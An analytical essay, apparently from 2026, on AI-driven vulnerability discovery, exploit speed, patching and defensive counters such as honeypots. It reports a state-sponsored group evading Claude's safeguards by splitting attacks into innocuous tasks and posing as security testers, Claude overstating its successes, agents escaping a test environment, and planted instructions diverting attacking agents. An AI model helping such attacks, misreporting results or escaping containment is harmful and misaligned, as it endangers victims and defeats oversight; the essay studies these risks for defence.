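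The ledger must leave out some fixes, since Mozilla alone made more than 217. VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws. Maintainers usually publish such an entry along with a fix, so they have probably fixed some flaws that Anthropic still lists as open. The total number of findings is uncertain too. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) says that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. That is more than three times the ledger's November total, so it presumably includes flaws that partners found in their own products. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained after the May report that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The ledger has since let outsiders check some of the findings, but they still can't check most of them.

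Anthropic blames the delay on human review. On 8 October it said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This moves the review work to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports and had gone through 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Curl is unusually well audited, so other projects probably get a higher share of useful reports.

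A fix protects users only once they install it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's annual data breach report, which found that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The security firm Dream watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and then use it against government customers.

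### How likely is a head start to work?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that defenders deploy their protection in time. Selected defenders get the model at time zero, and the developer plans to release it to everyone at time τ. The head start succeeds if the defenders deploy their protection before τ and before the adversary obtains a substitute by building one, stealing one or downloading a competitor's model.

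Commey assumes that each side finishes at a constant rate. In any short period d*t*, defenders who are still working finish with probability μ d*t*, and an adversary who still lacks a substitute gets one with probability λ d*t*. The average wait is then 1/μ for defenders and 1/λ for the adversary.

The chance that the defenders have not finished by time *t* is e^(−μ*t*), so the chance that they finish in the short period just after *t* is μe^(−μ*t*) d*t*. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute by then is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives

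P = ∫ μe^(−(μ+λ)*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if the developer never released the model. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, which means that the adversary needs about a year on average. Suppose the window is half a year. If the defenders need six months on average, μ is 2 and

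P = 2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) = 0.678 × 0.771 ≈ 0.52

If they need only two months, μ is 6 and the chance rises to 0.84. The table adds two variations.

| Adversary's average wait | Window | Defenders need 6 months (μ = 2) | Defenders need 2 months (μ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year (λ = 0.95) | 6 months | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| About a year (λ = 0.95) | 12 months | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 5 months (λ = 2.4) | 6 months | 0.40 | 0.70 |

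Slow defenders gain more from working three times as fast than from doubling the window. Even an endless window would raise their chance of success in the first row only to 0.68. In a more extreme example from Commey, with μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, defenders with a full year of exclusive access succeed only 11% of the time.

The five-month row is closer to what happened in 2026, when GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview in less than five months, although one case cannot establish an average. Verizon's median of 43 days corresponds to a μ of about 5.9, but it covers only installing an existing patch. Defenders who also have to find the flaw, confirm it and write the patch will be slower, so the right-hand column is probably too optimistic. With λ at 0.95, a window as short as Z.ai's would succeed about 9% of the time for the slower defenders and 24% for the faster ones.

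Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey chose the values only to illustrate the model. He lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need, including how long defenders take to turn access into installed protection. The formula also treats protection as a single event, though in practice defenders fix some flaws and not others. It leaves out leaks from the selected recipients, though Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos through an Anthropic supplier.

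### When restriction delays defenders more

Restricting a model delays everyone who has no other way to get the capability. Commey uses λ_S for the rate at which the adversary finds a substitute and λ_D for the same rate among ordinary defenders outside the programme. If λ_S is higher than λ_D, the restriction gives the adversary more time with the capability than those defenders get.

In his baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70. After a year of restriction, the adversary has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%, and the ordinary defender with probability 50%. An immediate release would have given the capability to both, raising the adversary's chance of having it by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. The adversary gains more from release if defenders have better alternatives than it does. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, release raises the adversary's chance by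 82 points and the defender's by 22.

This can happen because an intelligence service can steal weights or pay intermediaries for access, while a small water company cannot. But that does not mean developers should publish everything. A petty criminal may have no substitute, so release gives him the whole capability, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are public.

Commey compares four policies: permanent restriction, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. With his baseline values, the defender-first window does slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Each policy is best in some of the 2,048 combinations of values he tries. Open weights with safeguards are best in 43.6% of them and the defender-first window in 31.3%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he tries. Permanent restriction,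 for example, is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The model helps show which facts matter, but somebody would have to measure them before using it to choose a policy.

Hugging Face ran into a restriction of this kind in July while defending itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. Its staff needed to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the material because it contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. The attacking models were running with reduced refusals.

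The case shows that safeguards can delay a legitimate defender during an emergency, but it does not show how often this happens or how much time GLM-5.2 saved. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that commercial services refuse. It did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. Commey instead suggests an emergency mode in which the provider lifts some limits for responders it has already identified and logs what they do. Anthropic did something similar in October, when it offered additional vetted security teams access to Claude with reduced safeguards.

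### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

Commey's model also leaves out how defenders' work can help attackers. In software it helps them considerably, because they can study each published fix before users install it. Building an exploit used to take much of this interval, known as the patch gap. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit after disclosure.

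Xiao and colleagues tested how far Anthropic's models shorten this work. They started with 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had published each fix in its source code before shipping it to users, with a median gap of 19 days. The models saw the change to the code and a severity rating but not Mozilla's private notes, and they had no internet access. An automatic grader accepted an exploit only if it worked on the old version and failed on the corrected one.

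Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 8 of the 18 fixes. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Users would have had to wait 18 days for the version that corrected the first flaw it exploited. Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. Many of the models could make the program crash, but they differed more in whether they could turn a crash into control of the program. The test used the JavaScript engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences, so these were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.

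Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, which should make its patches harder to study. Xiao and colleagues gave the models 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Mythos Preview produced 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced any. An attacker would need a way onto the machine before using one of these exploits, but the result suggests that keeping source code closed no longer delays attackers much.

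It also casts doubt on how companies decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it used one of the "unlikely" ones to gain full control.

Attackers can download GLM-5.3, which they could not do with Mythos Preview. The October experiment by Ament and colleagues, in which GLM-5.3 compromised six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, is therefore better evidence of what ordinary criminals could do. It used the complete browser, unlike Anthropic's test, and the team tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They described the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies that ran the model for them blocked the task.

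GLM-5.3's failure against Chrome shows that a well-defended product can still withstand attacks by this model. Ament and colleagues are not very reassured, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Even for Firefox, their results don't mean that anyone with $1,000 could attack its 200 million users. A criminal would also have to prepare the attack, bring victims to a malicious web page and avoid detection.

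### Can defenders close the gap?

Software makers have started to release fixes more often. Firefox moved its small updates from roughly monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome now updates weekly too. Oracle went from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). A weekly schedule is a large improvement on 19 days, but if every fix went into the next weekly release, the average wait would be three and a half days, longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 took for its fastest Firefox exploit.

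Ament and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, so that attackers can't learn of the flaw early from published source code. Open-source projects may find this hard because they normally write and review code in public. Projects can also avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Once the update is out, though, attackers can study it even if the source code is private, as the Windows results show.

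Secrecy before the release also has limits. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this custom no longer works, partly because it depends on nobody else having found the same flaw. An attacker may already know about it when the 90 days begin. If maintainers rush out a fix instead, they have less time to test it.

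Computer owners have to hurry too. Under Microsoft's automatic service for companies, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the machines, and the service forces a restart only on day 11. Companies have reasons to go slowly. In April a Windows security update failed to install on many servers and could make the servers that manage an organisation's logins restart repeatedly. Microsoft corrected it on 19 April. An organisation that waited a week avoided this problem but spent that week exposed to the flaws the update was meant to fix.

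### Black October

The events of October 2026, which centred on PHP, tested these responses. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify. On 20 October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, its maintainers announced an emergency update for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups had found the flaws with AI. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, and Google's security company Wiz used its own models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work.

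The maintainers gave website owners 18 hours' notice so they could install the update as soon as it appeared. But Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the attack, and others used AI to work out the flaw from it. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Attempted attacks grew from thousands before the leak to millions, according to Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive. The US National Security Agency told site owners to install the update at once or go offline until they could, and several European governments took websites down. The update did not cover older versions of PHP, which many sites still use, so volunteers had to help write fixes for those.

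Other warnings came in the same week. An Indian company, eMudhra, had issued security keys so weak that attackers could have impersonated legitimate websites, and one of the keys was the number 4. GitLab, a service where programmers store and build code, patched a flaw that affected 12 years of releases and had the highest possible severity score. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude's help. Security workers began to call the month "Black October".

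Confirmed break-ins through the PHP flaws were far fewer than attempts. In The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, the security firm Hunt.io said the criminals it followed seemed to have failed to build a working tool by the afternoon of 22 October. Prince had seen only anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins. In November, VulnCheck found attackers using only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited about 5 or 6% of known flaws. However, many of the 442 are recent, and VulnCheck can count only detected attacks.

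Other attacks that month did rely on AI. Reuters reported on 19 October that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and two days later Microsoft described a hacker who had automated attacks on hundreds of organisations. Japanese and South Korean companies also faced a wave of AI-assisted attacks. But people were quick to blame AI even when nobody had confirmed its role, as with an attack on French supermarkets' refrigerators.

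The PHP case is the best evidence so far for giving defenders access first. Two groups found the flaws independently, which suggests that criminals with similar tools would soon have found them too, and early access helped researchers report them first. The programme helped less with the work that followed. A small group of maintainers had to fix the flaws, keep them secret and reach the owners of tens of millions of websites within hours, and they managed only part of this.

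The people doing such work are more optimistic about it. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, thinks the bugs that AI finds are usually exotic and hard for attackers to use. Prince predicts about two years in which every week feels like a crisis, but he thinks the clean-up will leave the internet safer. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer expects people to be able to fix every bug, and that Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, doubts there is time to patch all critical infrastructure. Both companies sell AI for security work, which could give them a motive to stress the danger, but they would also have a motive to say that their programmes were succeeding.

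### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

A few weeks before Black October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the fear of Mythos was exaggerated. If Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the release would have accelerated an existing rise in security incidents, not caused a sudden change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. It had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign of harm from it.

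Lambert's critics answered that hardly anyone had predicted a true disaster, so he checked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more carefully that the consequences could be severe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Claude Mythos #2*) had predicted chaos, which Lambert now calls a more reasonable forecast. Some people did predict disaster, then, but none had occurred by the end of October. Governments had taken sites offline as a precaution, but attackers had not crippled public infrastructure.

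Lambert still largely stands by his claim, though he says he is nervous about it and is no expert on security. He expects an expensive and turbulent change in how the whole industry maintains software, and now doubts that "fine" was the right word for it. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system is working, but the strain could equally mean that the system has little spare capacity. His better argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, does nothing until a victim visits the attacker's page.

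Black October is less relevant to this dispute than its timing suggests, because Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's closed models. Website owners would have faced the same rush to patch if GLM-5.3 had never existed. A quiet September also doesn't show that attackers had no use for GLM-5.3. They might have needed more than a month to build it into their operations, and espionage groups try not to be noticed.

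Lambert's comparison also leaves out the months between April and August. An open release of Mythos in April would have reached attackers before Mozilla had shipped its 271 fixes and before most of Glasswing's partners had searched their own products. If that work removed many of the flaws attackers would have used, we can infer little from the calm after GLM-5.3's release about what would have happened in April. If it removed few of them, Lambert's claim looks stronger, but Glasswing achieved little with its head start. The public record suggests that the answer depends on the software. Firefox was clearly better protected by August than in April, while most of the open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger still had no recorded fix.

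## Which military counters work in software?

Besides patching weaknesses, armed forces respond to a new weapon by studying captured specimens, adding armour, setting out decoys, shooting the weapon down and cutting off its supplies. Some of these counters carry over to software almost unchanged. Others work only because a weapon is a physical object, which can be in only one place at a time and is lost to its owner once destroyed.

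| Counter in war | Nearest equivalent in software | How close | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a captured weapon | Studying malicious code, or a provider's logs of an attack run on its own model | Close | Attackers who run their own model leave the provider no logs |
| Armour | Memory-safe languages and mathematical proof | Close | Old code stays in use, and some kinds of flaw get through |
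| Decoys | Fake pages, passwords and servers | Close | Honest AI agents may take the bait too |
| Dispersal | Isolated networks | Close | Separate machines with the same program have the same flaws |
| Jamming | Misleading an AI agent, or cutting its connection to a hosted model | Partial | A model on the attacker's own machines has no such connection |
| Cutting supply | Limits on chips and on access to hosted models | Partial | Neither reaches weights that somebody has already copied |
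| Attrition | None | Poor | Using or blocking a copy does not use it up |
| Distance and warning time | Catching an intruder during the attack | Poor | The warning comes after the intruder is inside |
| Counting weapons | Testing what available models can do | Poor | Nobody can count copies of a file |
| Recapture | None for weights | Poor | The thief still has a copy |

### Examining a captured weapon

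The team from HMS Vernon had one magnetic mine to study, but someone who captures malicious software can copy it and run it as often as they like on an isolated computer. Sometimes they don't need to capture it, because the code is public. The developer of ARTEX, a program that directs several AI agents through an attack, published its code in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminals and spies were using it by late August, in some cases gaining privileged access within hours of first targeting an organisation. By November the researchers had run ARTEX more than a hundred times to test a defence against it.

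A company that hosts an AI model can get something better than a specimen, because its logs also record what the attackers asked for. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

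The operators had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When they entered a target, the software split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave each to Claude separately. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second.

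Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The logs showed details of the operation that a captured program would not. People still chose the targets and decided which stolen data to take. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, so its advantage came from coordinating them. Claude also exaggerated its successes, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

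But Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so it would have missed any work the group did with other models. Its report contains no internet addresses or files that other organisations could search for in their own networks, and outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic still gets a lot of intelligence from monitoring Claude, and its September 2026 report on misuse covered more than thirty groups. An attacker running GLM-5.3 on its own servers would appear only in its own logs.

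### Armour

Armour lets a vehicle survive some of the shots that hit it. The closest equivalent in software is to write programs in a way that rules out a whole class of mistake. In the older languages C and C++, programmers themselves have to make sure their code never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. If they make a mistake, an attacker may be able to overwrite other parts of the program and take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors with automatic checks, many of which happen before the program runs.

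Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust while leaving much of the old code in place. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50 a year, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not drop simply because other flaws became more common. Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

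Vander Stoep also compares error rates. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potentially exploitable memory error, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one error is very uncertain, but even the usual 95% upper limit for a count of one, about 5.6 errors, would be only 1.1 per million lines. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. Even if they eventually found fifty times as many errors in the Rust code, its error rate would still be about a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

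Armour makes a vehicle heavier and slower, but Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers. They had to undo larger changes in Rust about a quarter as often as in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust leave other weaknesses open. More than 80% of Android's flaws in 2025 were not memory errors, though memory errors tend to be among the most dangerous. In any language, a programmer can forget to check whether a user is allowed to open a record, and Rust would not have stopped eMudhra from using the number 4 as a security key. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" sections, where programmers do some of the safety checks themselves because they need to control hardware or connect to older code.

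Engineers can go further with formal verification, in which they write down exactly what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah used random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found a few in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, but none in the part its developers had proved correct, even after about six years of processor time searching for them.

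Proving that software meets its requirements has taken a lot of labor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, verifying Android's 5 million lines of Rust would take more than 11,000 person-years. A proof also does not help if the engineers wrote down the wrong requirements.

AI could make both kinds of armour cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals to have AI rewrite large amounts of existing code to make it more secure. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) think formal verification of all software may become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but not for most. A small manufacturer cannot rewrite a control program it bought twenty years ago from a supplier that no longer exists.

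### Decoys

During the Second World War, Britain lit fires in open country so that German bombers would attack empty fields. Computer defenders also use decoys, often called honeypots, such as fake servers, pages and passwords. An honest user has no reason to touch them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, found that decoys slowed and confused experienced human hackers and set off alarms that exposed them. She attributes this to human limitations, so it was unclear whether decoys would work on AI.

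Decoys worked very well in tests by Roh and colleagues. Before an attack, an AI model reads an application's source code and plans fake pages and credentials for it. Software then monitors visitors and treats anyone who uses a fake credential, or sends an attack to a page the plan marked as risky, as a confirmed attacker. It sends every new request from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application containing fake secrets, so even an attacker with a working exploit may break into only the copy.

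Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 vulnerable web applications without this defence and 5 with it. The researchers had designed the defence using the same applications and attacker, so they also tested a different attacker, ARTEX, on 20 new applications. It broke into 15 without the defence and none with it. Across all the ARTEX tests with decoys, its exploit worked on the copy in about half of the runs. In 30 of 120 attempts it reported a fake secret as real, and in five of those it had correctly labelled something else as a decoy. Planning the defence typically cost $2 to $2.40 per application.

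A real attacker would have an easier time than ARTEX did. All of ARTEX's traffic reached the application through a single channel, so the software could always recognize it as the same visitor. An attacker who kept changing internet addresses could appear to be a new visitor each time. A first request that exploits a flaw immediately could also reach the real application before the software has anything to react to.

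Redirecting confirmed attackers seems to work better than only hoping that they prefer the bait. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that adapts its answers to an AI agent's actions but leaves the vulnerable page within the agent's reach. According to Roh and colleagues, the honeypot reduced the attack success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. The tests differed, so these figures are not directly comparable.

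Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, found out what happens when a defender has an easier option than deception. He built a small records service with a debugging page that revealed the key to the records. In an exploratory test, a small AI model ignored all the decoys around this page, took the key and copied the records in six requests. He then ran 20 sessions with each of three versions of the service, using an even smaller model:

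| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Debugging page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Debugging page reveals a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the mistake was enough to protect the records. The fake key added an alarm, which is still useful because it tells the defender that somebody is attacking. Decoys probably prevent more break-ins when the defender has not yet found the application's flaw, as in Roh and colleagues' tests.

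In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent already had the right key but found the fake one, used it and lost access. As companies give more work to AI agents, touching a decoy will become weaker evidence of bad intent. Ghifiardi's system cut a suspect off for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from such a mistake.

### Dispersal

An air force can spread its aircraft over many airfields so that a single raid cannot destroy them all. Companies similarly divide their networks so that an intruder who gets into the accounts department's computers cannot reach the factory's, and some keep their most important machines off the internet. Many of NotPetya's victims had not divided their networks this way.

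Isolation tends to fail at the connections people leave open for convenience. The computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet probably got in on a USB drive. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through the software store they needed for their work.

Aircraft at distant airfields are also independent targets, since a bomb that hits one airfield does not damage the next. Keeping websites in different buildings does not protect them in this way. When researchers disclosed the PHP flaws in October, tens of millions of sites around the world became vulnerable at once because they ran the same program. Spreading that risk would mean using different programs for the same job, which costs more and gives maintainers more code to patch.

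### Jamming and cutting supply

An attacking AI agent has no pilot to lose contact with, unlike the jammed drones in Ukraine. But it has to read whatever its target sends back, so a defender can mislead it. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky hid valuable systems behind misleading text and trapped agents in loops. Other researchers have planted instructions in decoys to divert agents. Ghifiardi avoided such tricks because they depend on how a particular model reacts. An attacker might get around them by switching models, much as a drone pilot switches frequencies.

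Defenders can also cut the attacker's connection to the target. In October, the NSA told owners of unpatched PHP sites to go offline. But a shop that takes its website down loses its sales, which is what some attackers want.

If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can instead cut the agent's connection to the model. This resembles jamming a drone. An attacker can get around it by running an open-weight model on its own machines, much as a drone operator can get around jamming by using a fibre-optic cable.

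Cutting supply has a similar limit. In 1944 Allied bombers attacked the plants that made fuel for Germany's aircraft and tanks. AI models also need a continuing supply of chips and electricity, so a government that restricts chips can limit how many copies of a model a rival runs and how quickly it trains the next one. (A later section discusses whether such controls work.) But an attacker searching for software flaws needs few chips. The 32 chips that ran Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour to rent, and export controls could not realistically keep that much computing power from every criminal group. Cutting off access to a hosted model, as Washington did with Fable 5, also does not stop attackers from running models they have downloaded.

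### Attrition, warning, counting and recapture

The RAF lost an average of 5.8% of the bombers it sent on each Berlin raid. At that rate, a crew had less than an even chance of surviving twelve raids. Air defences can therefore win without stopping any single raid, by destroying aircraft and crews faster than the enemy can replace them. A failed cyberattack uses up some computing power and perhaps a few accounts, but the attacker still has the model and the exploit and can try again a minute later.

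Skilled people used to be the one resource that attackers found hard to replace. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences relied on this scarcity because it limited how many organisations could face a serious attack at once. Murphy and Stone add that well-paid technology jobs drew skilled people away from crime and that police arrested some of the others. The GTG-1002 campaign, in which humans did only a small share of the work, suggests that AI weakens all of these limits on attackers.

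Defenders can still make each attempt less likely to succeed. If an attacker must get through several independent protections, each of which stops 90% of attempts, adding one more cancels out a tenfold increase in attacks. But the assumption of independence may not hold, because an attacker who learns how to get past one protection can do it every time, and may find that the same trick works on others.

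An exploit loses its value once the flaw is fixed everywhere, so an attacker can run out of secret exploits. But every copy of an exploit loses its value at the same time, however many times the attacker has used it.

Radar gave Britain several minutes' warning of a bomber raid, but cyberattacks are more like V-2 rockets, which arrived faster than sound. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes the tactical level, where attacks happen at network speed, from the slower operational and strategic levels. Most of a defender's time to react comes after the break-in. In the AISI test described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to take over a well-secured network, so a security team that noticed the attack in the first hour could still have stopped it. Automated systems can react much faster. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a decoy detected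 a login and the system blocked the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the login starting.

Counting weapons is even harder to reproduce in software. During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites photographed each other's missile silos, so each government knew roughly what it faced and could check whether the other was keeping to a treaty. A copied file looks like any other data on a disk. Nobody knows how many copies of GLM-5.3 exist or how many exploits an intelligence service holds. Governments can't test models they don't know about. They can test open models to learn what an attacker might be able to do, but not how many attackers are doing it.

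Recapturing a stolen gun takes it away from the thief, but seizing a stolen file removes only one copy. For a stolen exploit, fixing the flaw is better than recapture because it makes every copy useless against patched computers, but there is no comparable fix for stolen model weights.

### Two advantages that weapons lack

In 1940 the Royal Navy had to fit a cable to every ship it wanted to protect from magnetic mines, whereas Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox once and send the same patch to all its users. An exploit for that flaw stops working against everyone who installs the patch, even if the defenders never learn who has the exploit.

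Software updates can also spread an attacker's worm, as they did with NotPetya, or a vendor's mistake. In July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

A company that hosts a model can cut off a user or change how the model responds to everyone. An arms manufacturer usually has no such control over a rifle it has sold. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts and improved the classifiers it uses to detect cyberattacks in all its customers' requests. Banned users can open new accounts, but this takes some extra work each time.

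### Does more searching help attackers or defenders?

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, though finding them ought to help defenders because one fix can protect everyone. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when both sides increase their efforts, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Let *A* be the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, each measured by the number of flaws it would be expected to find. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

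usable flaws = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The "min" means that nobody can find more flaws than there are. If both sides find the same share *p* of the flaws, the formula becomes *Np*(1 − *p*).

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 of them, the defender has probably found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9 usable. If each side finds 50, the defender has found 25 of the attacker's 50, which leaves 25. If each side finds 90, only 9 of the attacker's 90 are still usable. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, and then helps the defender.

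This happens because the number of flaws is limited and a flaw that both sides know is no use to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of a land invasion, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones can cover all of it. They do not expect this pattern everywhere. If a ship defends itself with interceptors that sometimes miss, doubling the number of missiles and interceptors doubles the expected number of hits. The ship is unlikely ever to launch enough interceptors to stop every missile.

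Defenders aren't safe until both sides can find nearly all the flaws. When each side finds 90% of them, the attacker has as many usable flaws as when each finds 10%, and one may be enough for an attack. In this example, both sides would have to find about 99 of the 100 flaws before the expected number of usable ones fell below one.

The simple model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left. It treats a flaw as fixed as soon as a defender finds it. The next table relaxes this last assumption. In the third column, only half of the defenders' fixes reach users. In the last column, a machine gets no updates, while attackers learn about every flaw that defenders fix elsewhere.

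| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable if all fixes arrive at once | Usable if half the fixes arrive | Usable on a machine that is never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 99 |

When only half the fixes arrive, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as both sides search more, and never starts to fall. On the machine without updates, the defenders' searching makes things worse, because the attacker can use any flaw that either side has found. The figure of 99 is an upper limit, because even Mythos Preview could not turn every published fix into an exploit.

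New code weakens the result too. If programmers add 10 flaws a month and defenders remove a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, the program settles at about 50 flaws. If AI doubled both rates, it would still settle at about 50. According to Murphy and Stone, Lohn expects AI to lead to more numerous and more complex products to defend, though it may also help programmers design them with fewer flaws.

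*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which attackers' activity keeps growing until somebody removes the flaw. Defenders can keep the number of exploits under control only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than defenders both discover and patch flaws. In a numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and exploits grow without limit. In Project Glasswing, by contrast, discovery ran far ahead of patching. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models that case and adds that overloaded teams get worse at recognising which flaws are urgent. Both models suggest that a defender should spend its next dollar on whichever step is slower, which for most open-source projects in 2026 was clearly patching.

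AI might also help defenders in a way the simple model leaves out. Attackers and defenders who use the same tools will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. If the two sides' discoveries had a correlation of 0.5, the 25 usable flaws in the middle of the curve would fall to 12.5. Two groups found the PHP flaws with different companies' models, which suggests that the overlap can be large. But an attacker who knows which model the defenders use can look for the kinds of flaws it tends to miss.

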